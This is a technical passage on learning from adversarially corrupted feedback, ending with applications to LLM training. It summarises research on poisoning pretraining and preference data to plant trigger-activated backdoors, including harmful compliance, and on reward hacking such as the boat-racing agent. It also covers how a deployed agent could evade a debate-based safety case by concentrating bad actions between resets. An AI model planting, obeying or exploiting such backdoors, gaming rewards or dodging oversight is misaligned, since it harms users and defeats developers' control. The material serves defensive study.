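Every lower bound so far assumes that the adversary can alter any of the learner's evidence, including the feedback on any action. The most severe bounds also assume that the learner can stop collecting evidence about an action. Some settings break these assumptions. The section on unknown budgets explained how random play that the adversary can't see protects the learner, and the next section covers the protection provided by feedback about states other than the current one. The protections below come from outside information or from the structure of the problem.

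### Checking some rewards

Suppose the website can pay to audit a visit and find out whether a real person clicked. Rangi and colleagues model this as a learner that can choose, in any round, to observe the true reward instead of the altered one. The adversary cannot mask the true reward in audited rounds, however large its budget.

The simplest algorithm audits every play until it can identify the best arm with probability at least 1 − 1/T, then plays that arm for the rest of the run and ignores all further feedback. It needs on the order of log T/Δ² audits for each inferior arm, and its regret is of order log T/Δ, the same as on clean data. In the advertising example, with a million visitors and a gap of 0.02, that is about 34,500 audits and 690 lost clicks, ignoring constants. The fraudster can falsify the feedback from every unaudited visit without changing these figures.

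Rangi and colleagues also prove that the number of audits must grow about as fast as log T. Their adversary reports a reward of 0 in every unaudited round, so only the audits carry information. After N audits, the learner still picks the wrong arm with probability at least e^(−N·KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the arms' reward distributions. For regret of order log T, this probability must fall to about (log T)/T, which takes about (log T)/KL audits. The theorem excludes learners such as one that always shows ad A.

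For click rates of 5% and 3%, log T/KL is about 2,800, whereas the formula with Δ² gives 34,500, which is enough. Most of the difference is because that formula allows for rewards as noisy as coin tosses, and rare clicks are less noisy.

A second algorithm, Secure-UCB, mixes auditing with ordinary play, which avoids the small risk that auditing lasts until the end of the run. Its constants are so large that, with a gap of 0.02, its guarantee applies only for about 97 million visitors or more.

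### When the number of checks is limited

Logarithmic auditing works for a fixed gap. If the learner can make at most N checks and the gap can be chosen afterwards, an adversary with no budget limit can force regret of order T√(K/N). The proof sets the gap at √(K/N)/4, which is too small for N checks to reveal reliably, and replaces every unchecked reward with a fair coin toss. For two arms and a million rounds, the bound is:

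| Checks N | T√(K/N) | Loss that the proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 141,000 | 8,200 |
| 10,000 | 14,100 | 820 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,410 | 82 |

The bound falls to √(KT), the benchmark without corruption, only when the learner checks a constant fraction of all rounds. If each check counts as much as a lost click, the number of checks plus the regret is at least on the order of T^(2/3), or about 10,000 for a million rounds.

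When the adversary has a budget too, a limited number of checks caps the damage. Against an action-blind adversary, Rangi and colleagues give an algorithm with B checks whose regret is of order

min{C∞, T/√B}

apart from factors of K, logarithms and the clean-data term. With 10,000 checks, a budget of 100,000 adds about 10,000 to the regret instead of 100,000. The proof also counts a loss of up to B during the checks themselves, which the printed theorem leaves out.

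Small corruption budgets do as much harm with checks as without them. If the gap is about 1/√B, it is too small for the checks to reveal, and a budget of C∞ can mask it for about C∞·√B rounds. This forces a loss of order C∞ if the run is that long, and of order T/√B otherwise. With 10,000 checks, a gap of 0.01 and a budget of 200, the adversary can mask the gap for 20,000 rounds, and the learner loses about 100, which is half the budget, the same as without any checks.

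For an action-observing adversary with a known budget, Rangi and colleagues sketch a similar guarantee. They leave the case of an unknown budget open.

Auditing is plausible where someone can trace a reward to its source, as with a purchase or a medical result. It becomes difficult when the options are nearly equal, because halving the gap between them quadruples the number of checks needed.

### A few trusted examples among mostly false data

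In the hospital example from the section on logged data, either all 1,000 patients who received drug A recovered or an adversary falsified every one of their records. The logged data can't distinguish these two possibilities, but checking any one of the records would show which is true.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies learning when most of the data may be false. A share α of the records is genuine, and an adversary chooses the rest. If α is at most 1/2, no method can always return one correct answer, because the adversary can build a false group that looks like the genuine one. If α is 20%, the adversary can build four such groups. A learner can still return a list of about 1/α answers, at least one of which is accurate. This is list-decodable learning, a notion Balcan and colleagues introduced in 2008.

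Suppose each record contains d measurements, and the genuine records have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. With at least d/α records, Charikar and colleagues find a list of order 1/α candidate means, one of which is within order

σ√(log(2/α)/α)

of the true mean. When at least 51% of the records are genuine, one candidate is enough.

Their algorithm first gives every record its own estimate and requires all the estimates to lie in a small ellipse. False records can affect the genuine ones only by changing the shape of the ellipse. The algorithm removes records that change it a lot, since these must be outliers, and keeps the others because they do little harm. It then groups the estimates into clusters and repeats the procedure in each one.

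A learner needs only about log m trusted records to pick the right candidate from a list of m. It can compare two candidates by projecting the trusted records onto the line that joins them. Each projection varies by at most about σ, no matter how many measurements a record contains.

For example, suppose a dataset has 100,000 records with 10,000 measurements each, and 20% of the records are genuine. Ignoring constants, the best of about five candidates is within 3.4σ of the true mean. A single trusted record is typically 100σ away, and a learner with only trusted records would need to average about 870 of them to get within 3.4σ. A learner that also has the untrusted data needs only a handful of trusted records to choose among the candidates.

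More untrusted data doesn't remove the remaining error. Charikar and colleagues show that an error of order σ√log(1/α), about 1.3σ in the example, is unavoidable even if the genuine records are Gaussian and a small trusted sample is available. They don't know where the best possible error lies between this rate and σ√(1/α). A rate better than √(1/α) would improve on the best efficient methods for separating well-spaced clusters, so there may be no fast algorithm that reaches the lower bound.

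The method works because genuine records cluster around the answer. In linear classification, records don't identify the answer in this way, and the general guarantee is no better than that of a classifier that ignores the data. Untrusted data also help little when each play gives only a 0 or a 1. In the section on contamination fractions, two arms with true means of 0.55 and 0.5 both appeared to return a 1 in 52.25% of plays. About 540 trusted plays of each arm would identify the better one 95% of the time, and adding the contaminated plays hardly reduces that number.

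Many organizations could check a few records carefully, but the trusted records must be a random draw from the genuine population. If a hospital checks only the records of patients who are easy to reach, it may choose the wrong candidate.

### Visitors who vary enough

An adversary needs little corruption to mislead a learner that doesn't know the corruption budget, because the learner soon stops playing the arm that looks worse. This attack fails if rewards are linear in the features and visitors vary enough, because every play then gives evidence about all the weights.

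In the setting of Bogunovic and colleagues, the features of each option in each round are a center plus a random perturbation. Someone hostile may choose the centers, but not the perturbations. The quantity λ₀ measures how much the features vary in the direction where they vary least, counting only the options that a greedy learner would pick. The regret bound for the greedy learner in the section on masking follows from four steps:

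1. After t rounds, the learner has at least λ₀t/16 units of evidence about the weights in every direction, once t is large enough. This depends only on the features, so altering rewards doesn't change it.
2. Tampering that totals C therefore shifts the estimated weights by at most 16C/(λ₀t).
3. The learner loses at most twice the error in its weights in each round.
4. Summed over all rounds, tampering adds regret of order C log T/λ₀. Ordinary noise adds √(dT)/λ₀, up to logarithms.

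When λ₀ is 0.1, the adversary needs a budget of at least 625 to keep the estimate wrong by 0.1 after a million rounds, and at least 6,250 after ten million. In the two-arm proof, by contrast, a budget of twice the clean regret is enough, and for a good algorithm this budget grows no faster than √T.

Even with varied features, the masking argument shows that a loss of order C is unavoidable, because the features give no evidence about the weights while the adversary hides every mean reward. Varied features only prevent the adversary from making a small corruption budget last for the whole run.

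The upper bound grows as 1/λ₀, and λ₀ is at most 1/d because the feature vectors have length at most 1. The rate of about √T + C therefore assumes that λ₀ and the number of features, d, stay fixed. For small Gaussian perturbations with standard deviation η, the bound grows as 1/η².

The simulations by Bogunovic and colleagues are consistent with this. In one of them, the adversary had a budget of 50 and reversed the sign of the rewards. Without perturbations, the greedy learner's regret was still rising linearly after 5,000 rounds, but with η = 0.5 it had nearly leveled off. In a test with features derived from real movie ratings, the greedy learner recovered from all the attacks without added perturbation.

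A website with many kinds of visitors may meet this condition, but a single feature that hardly varies makes λ₀ small. The two advertisements without visitor data don't meet it at all. The argument also requires that rewards be linear and that the adversary can't alter the features.

### Errors that vanish at the best action

In both the masking argument and the two-arm proof, the adversary hides the best arm by lowering its reward. If the adversary can instead change the reward of arm a by at most ρΔ(a), a fixed share ρ of that arm's gap, it can't change the best arm's reward, because the best arm has no gap. With ρ = 0.25, the fraudster can raise ad B's click rate from 3% to at most 3.5% and can't change ad A's. The apparent gap is still at least 0.015, so the website needs at most about 1.8 times as many displays to see that A is better as it would without fraud.

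With linear rewards the limit on ρ is stricter, since small errors on many actions can add up in the estimated weights. An algorithm with a known budget can have regret R of order d√T + dC. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total cost of the errors can then be worked out as follows:

1. The change in each round is at most ρ times the learner's loss in that round, so C is at most ρR.
2. Therefore R ≤ d√T + dρR.
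3. If ρ is at most 1/(2d), the last term is at most R/2, and R is at most 2d√T.

The learner can set the algorithm's corruption budget to √T. As long as the corruption stays within this budget, the regret R is at most 2d√T, which keeps ρR at most √T, so the budget holds. The learner doesn't need to know ρ exactly. Corruption still adds regret in proportion to C, but C stays small because the learner rarely plays actions with large errors.

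Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this when the model has gap-dependent misspecification. Under this condition, the true reward of each action a is within ρΔ(a) of a linear function, where Δ(a) is how much worse a is than the best action. They also give a specialized algorithm that keeps regret at order d√T for ρ up to order 1/√d. With d = 64 features, 1/√d is 0.125, so, ignoring constants, an action that is worse than the best by 0.5 can have a model error of about 0.06. By contrast, in the section on dimensions, an error of 0.01 on every action, including the best, forced a loss of about 0.08 per round.

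The 2,112 overlapping actions from that section show why ρ can't be much larger. Suppose the best action has a true reward of 1 and all the others have a true reward of 0. A linear model that fits the best action exactly is then wrong about the others by at most 1/8 of their gap. The learner observes only zeros until it tries the best action, which may never happen if there are enough actions. Liu and colleagues prove that regret must grow linearly in T on some problems once ρ exceeds 1/√d by a logarithmic factor. This disproves the conjecture that a constant ρ is tolerable, made by the group that introduced the condition in 2023.

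The condition fits unintentional modeling errors better than attacks. Engineers often model good behavior carefully and bad behavior roughly, but a fraudster who wants to promote ad B has an incentive to alter the clicks on ad A. The learner also can't confirm the condition from its data, because the permitted error depends on gaps it doesn't know.

The result extends to sequential decisions whose transitions are approximately linear in d features, provided the total model error along each policy is at most ρ times that policy's shortfall from the best one. Liu and colleagues show that regret is of order √(d³H²T) for ρ up to about 1/(dH), where H is the number of steps. With ten features and ten steps, the model error can be up to about 1% of a policy's shortfall. The model can be badly wrong in parts of the process that only poor policies visit.

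## What the bounds say about training AI on partly adversarial feedback

Developers train large language models partly on data they can't fully check. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, it then learns from example answers. In preference learning, it shifts toward the answers that human raters or automated graders chose in pairwise comparisons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this by fitting a reward model to the comparisons and training the language model to score highly on it, usually with the PPO algorithm. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. An adversary could supply part of the data at any of these stages.

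The quantities in the bounds translate roughly as follows:

| In the theory | In training a language model |
|---|---|
| Feedback | A rater's choice, an automated grade or a web document |
| Budget C | The number of falsified judgments or planted documents |
| Contamination fraction ε | Their share of the data |
| Dimension d | The number of separate behaviours that the reward has to cover |
| Action-observing adversary | A hostile rater, who reads the answers before judging them |
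| Action-blind adversary | Someone who has to commit to false judgments before the model produces its answers |

The translation is loosest for d, because nobody knows how many independent behaviours a reward model has to represent.

### An illustration with 100,000 comparisons

In a hypothetical example, a developer collects 100,000 comparisons and an adversary can falsify 2% of them, so ε is 0.02 and C is 2,000. Of the 100,000 comparisons, 2,000 cover how the assistant answers questions about drug doses, and honest raters prefer the careful answer in 95% of these.

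If the adversary spreads its flips evenly, only 40 fall on drug doses, and the apparent preference for careful answers drops to 93% at worst. If it aims them at drug doses, 1,800 flips are enough to cut that preference from 95% to 5%. The data then look the same as if honest raters preferred the careless answer 95% of the time. As with the warehouse records in the section on logged data, collecting more comparisons in the same proportions doesn't help. With 50 behaviours that each have the same number of comparisons, dε is 1, so the adversary can corrupt every comparison for one of them.

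An accuracy check would probably miss this. Test comparisons held back from the same pool would contain the same kind of false judgments, and even against honest judgments the reward model would be wrong on only about 2% of the data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a reward model with low error on its data can still produce a policy with large regret, mainly because training on the reward moves the policy toward behaviour that the data rarely cover.

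Whether an adversary can concentrate its false judgments on one behaviour depends on who assigns the work. If 2% of raters are hostile and the developer assigns comparisons at random, the hostile raters judge about 2% of the comparisons on each behaviour. If raters choose their own tasks or write their own prompts, the hostile ones can all work on drug doses. People who write web pages always choose their topic. An automated grader with one blind spot also produces concentrated errors, even without an adversary.

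### Rewards that are wrong in the same place every time

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a problem with no corruption budget. In its model, a corrupt reward Markov decision process, each state has a true reward and a corruption function that determines what the learner observes there. The false reward is the same on every visit, so repeated visits don't average it out. In one example, a program trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets for points while losing every race. In another, an imaginary house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward.

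Their "no free lunch" theorem covers the case where any true reward function and any corruption function are possible. Every policy then has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst possible policy. The proof is a masking argument:

1. Take any world and build its mirror image, in which a state with true reward r has true reward 1 − r. Choose the mirror's corruption function so that the observed rewards stay the same.
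2. The learner makes the same observations in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step.
3. Suppose that over 100 steps the best policy in the first world earns 90 and the worst earns 10. The worst policy earns 90 in the mirror world and is the best one there.
4. A learner that earns g in the first world earns 100 − g in the mirror. Its regrets are 90 − g and g − 10, which add up to 80, so one of them is at least 40. The largest possible regret is 80.

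Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the theorem allows a world in which observed rewards have no connection to true ones. They then assume that some states are known to be safe and that at most q of the others are corrupt. They also assume that the learner can reach every state, stay in any of them and find high true rewards in many.

Two natural learners can still fail almost completely, one that maximizes the observed reward and a Bayesian one that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. With n risky states, each learner can lose 1 − 1/n per step in the long run, or 0.99 when n is 100. After exploring, the learner settles on one state. In another world with the same observations and only two corrupt states, that state has the lowest true reward, and the state that looked worst has the highest.

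A learner that picked a risky state at random and stayed there would do better in the worst case. Under these assumptions, the average true reward of the risky states is at least 1/2, so the learner would lose at most 1/2 per step on average. Everitt and colleagues develop this idea as quantilisation, in which the learner chooses at random among options that look good instead of always taking the one that looks best. Quantilisation helps when states with high rewards greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

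### Reports from other states

In the shower example, the robot observes the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, so nothing contradicts the false reading. Everitt and colleagues call feedback decoupled when the learner can also observe a state's reward from other states. They assume that at most q states give false reports and prove that the learner can recover every true reward if each state is observable either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. With q = 3, seven observing states are enough, because at most three are wrong and at least four report the true reward. Once the learner knows the true rewards, its regret grows more slowly than T.

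The exploration can take a long time. The proof uses a random walk and bounds the expected time by 4D·A^(2D)·S³, where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and D is the expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. For ten states, four actions and D = 2, the bound is about two million steps.

Everitt and colleagues list three sources of decoupled feedback: watching an expert act, reading stories about what people value, and occasional careful human evaluations. Preference data partly fit this description, since a rater judges a conversation from outside it. But the majority vote works only if the errors depend on where the report comes from. A rater who misunderstands drug doses will misjudge them from any viewpoint, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that other assumptions suit such errors better.

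Hostile raters are easier to outvote. If 2% of the raters in the illustration are hostile and the developer sends each comparison to five randomly chosen raters, hostile raters form a majority on about 8 of the 100,000 comparisons. This makes labelling five times as expensive, and it fails if the false judgments come from a single automated grader.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

In the bounds for logged data, a fixed amount of tampering does less harm as the data grow, which suggests that larger training sets dilute an attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this for pretraining in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They gave larger models more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and planted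 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in it.

Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, with the aim of creating a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured how much the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's text rose after the trigger, and counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

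The pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, using data sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time once the data contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The number needed depended more on the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model. Twenty examples were enough at the highest rate they tried, and 90 were enough at the lowest.

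This is consistent with the bounds for logged data if we measure contamination on the prompts that matter to the attack. Ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger phrase, so practically every document that does comes from the attacker, and the contaminated fraction of those documents is close to 100% however much clean text there is. Similarly, in the hospital example, all the records for one drug might be false. The theory doesn't predict how many documents an attacker needs, or explain why 250 should work and 100 should not.

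Further training on clean data also weakened the backdoors, and 50 to 100 examples of correct behaviour greatly reduced the one in GPT-3.5-turbo. Souly and colleagues didn't show that any of their attacks survives all the training that a commercial model goes through, and they tested only simple behaviours.

### Poisoned preferences

Experiments on preference data give much less uniform results. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3% of the pairs in a public set of human preferences so that the preferred answer mentioned a target, such as Tesla or immigration, whenever the prompt ended with a short trigger question. They trained 22 models with DPO. The attack increased how often a model mentioned the target after the trigger by an average of 0.7 percentage points for the most resistant model and 82 for the least resistant.

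Size didn't reliably protect a model or expose it:

| Model family | Average attack success in percentage points, by billions of parameters |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 8 (0.5), 29 (1.5), 16 (3), 31 (7), 78 (14), 54 (32) |
| Llama-2 | 67 (7), 12 (13) |
| Yi-1.5 | 2 (6), 0.7 (9) |

Most of the models behaved almost normally without the trigger. Fu and colleagues also found a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned pairs and the strength of the effect, so they warn that even small shares can change behaviour greatly.

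*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a weaker effect from more poisoning. The experiments used DPO to train two models on data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned so that the preferred answer expressed a negative attitude toward AI. On new prompts, the attack succeeded 30% of the time with a Pythia model and 7% with a Qwen model, although both had learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned training pairs. This may be because DPO teaches a model to rank one answer above another, which doesn't necessarily make the higher-ranked answer likely.

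*SAFER* (2025) cites two 2024 papers in which much smaller shares were enough. In one, poisoning 0.5% of the pairs created a harmful backdoor. In the other, an attacker who carefully chose which labels to flip needed to flip only 0.3%.

These experiments poison one stage of training, but Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned two in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. In the fine-tuning data, they replaced refusals with compliant answers for some harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. In the preference data, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs whose prompts contained the same phrase. The table shows how often a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model then complied with harmful requests containing the trigger.

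| Share of refusal examples poisoned | Preference method | Share of pairs flipped | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | DPO | 0 | near zero |
| 0 | DPO | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | DPO | 1% | near 100% |
| 2% | PPO | 0 | near zero |
| 0 | PPO | 5% | negligible |
| 2% | PPO | 5% | the backdoor returns |

Clean preference training seemed to remove the backdoor but only deactivated it, and a few flipped preference pairs brought it back. With PPO, a developer who tested each stage separately would conclude that both stages were safe. The corruption bounds cover one learner with one stream of data, so a guarantee for each stage doesn't imply a guarantee for the whole sequence.

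### Whether the bounds apply to large networks

A lower bound applies to every algorithm, including neural network training, so it rules out some promises regardless of the network's size. When some behaviours have little data, no developer can promise both the best performance on clean data and safety against an unknown share of false records. Nor can a developer promise that more data from the same sources will remove the error caused by a fixed share of false judgments. Experiments can't establish these limits, because a failed attack shows only that one attack failed. The proofs also indicate which protections could work, such as assigning raters at random or checking some judgments independently.

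However, the hard problems in these proofs come from very broad classes, in which any arm may be the best and playing one arm often gives no information about another. A language model has no fixed set of arms, rarely sees the same prompt twice, and generalises from some prompts to others. If pretraining has already taught it what careful medical advice looks like, a world in which people prefer careless advice 95% of the time is less plausible than the true one. The masking argument needs both worlds to remain possible, so such knowledge can weaken it, unless the adversary has also poisoned the pretraining data. No theorem measures how much this knowledge helps. Generalisation can also spread the damage. Fu and colleagues found that backdoors responded to triggers that weren't in the poisoned data.

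The bounds also describe what the best possible learner would lose, so they can't explain why the same 3% of poisoned pairs barely affected one network and took over another. Upper bounds transfer to neural networks even less well. *Low-Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021) notes that the standard √T guarantee for gradient descent requires a convex loss, which has no separate valleys where training can get stuck. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and Christiano's reasons for expecting a similar guarantee for them are heuristic. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), which analyses how an attacker can impose a chosen policy through false comparisons, says the theory of robustness for preference data still lacks a strong foundation.

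The lower bounds are therefore more useful for testing a claimed guarantee than for forecasting damage. If a developer claims that a method tolerates 2% false judgments, the claim must rest on an assumption that rules out those judgments making a preference appear reversed, and the developer should be able to state that assumption. Experiments are the only guide at present to how many false comparisons would harm a particular model, and their estimates range from 0.3% to more than 10% of the data.

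### When average regret is the wrong measure

Some alignment researchers already rely on regret bounds. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Two copies of the agent debate whether an answer is correct, a simulated human judge picks the winner, and the agent learns from the result. Training continues while the agent is in use, so the developer can correct changes in its behaviour.

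Let ρ be the most harm that a single decision can do, k the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and ε′ the share of wrong answers that remains after debate training. The loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, is then of order

ρk√T + ρε′T

With ρ = 1, k = 100 and ε′ = 1%, the two terms are 100,000 and 10,000 for a million decisions, ignoring constants. They are equal at 100 million decisions, and beyond that the second term is larger. It sets a floor on suboptimality, as a fixed contamination fraction does. Buhl and colleagues expect the judges' random mistakes to cancel out during training but worry about systematic ones. Hostile judgments are systematic, so the corruption bounds limit how small ε′ can be when some of the judges' data are false.

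Besides a small average, their argument requires that an unacceptable outcome take at least Z bad actions, and that the agent be unlikely to take that many before the developer resets its environment. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions between resets and 0.1% of them are bad, which is an average of ten per period. If the bad actions occur independently, the agent takes 20 or more in about one period in 300. An agent trying to cause harm could keep the same average but concentrate its bad actions in a single period. Buhl and colleagues assume conservatively that every error does as much harm as possible, but note that copies of the agent might still coordinate across resets. They also say the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques, partly because nobody knows how to guarantee that a model explores its best strategies during training.

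The approach works only in low-stakes settings, where a few decisions can't do much damage. When one action can be catastrophic, ρ is as large as everything at stake and the bound is too weak to be useful. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that most algorithms with regret guarantees assume mistakes are recoverable and in effect try every behaviour. They propose that the learner instead maximize the product of its payoffs, where the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. This product is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round.

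A regret of √T is usually considered very good, but it is far too high here. Over a million rounds, it allows an average risk of 0.1% per round, and the chance of surviving all of them is about e^(−1,000). To keep the total risk at 1%, the per-round risks have to add up to about 0.01. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore aims for subconstant regret, a total that shrinks toward zero as the planned run gets longer.

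Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner must either keep asking a mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard online setting, their algorithm's regret and its rate of asking both go to zero as the run gets longer. Even a small amount of tampering with the mentor's answers would undo this guarantee. An adversary that falsifies the first few answers can make two worlds with different safe actions look the same to the learner, and the expected loss during those rounds doesn't shrink as the run gets longer.
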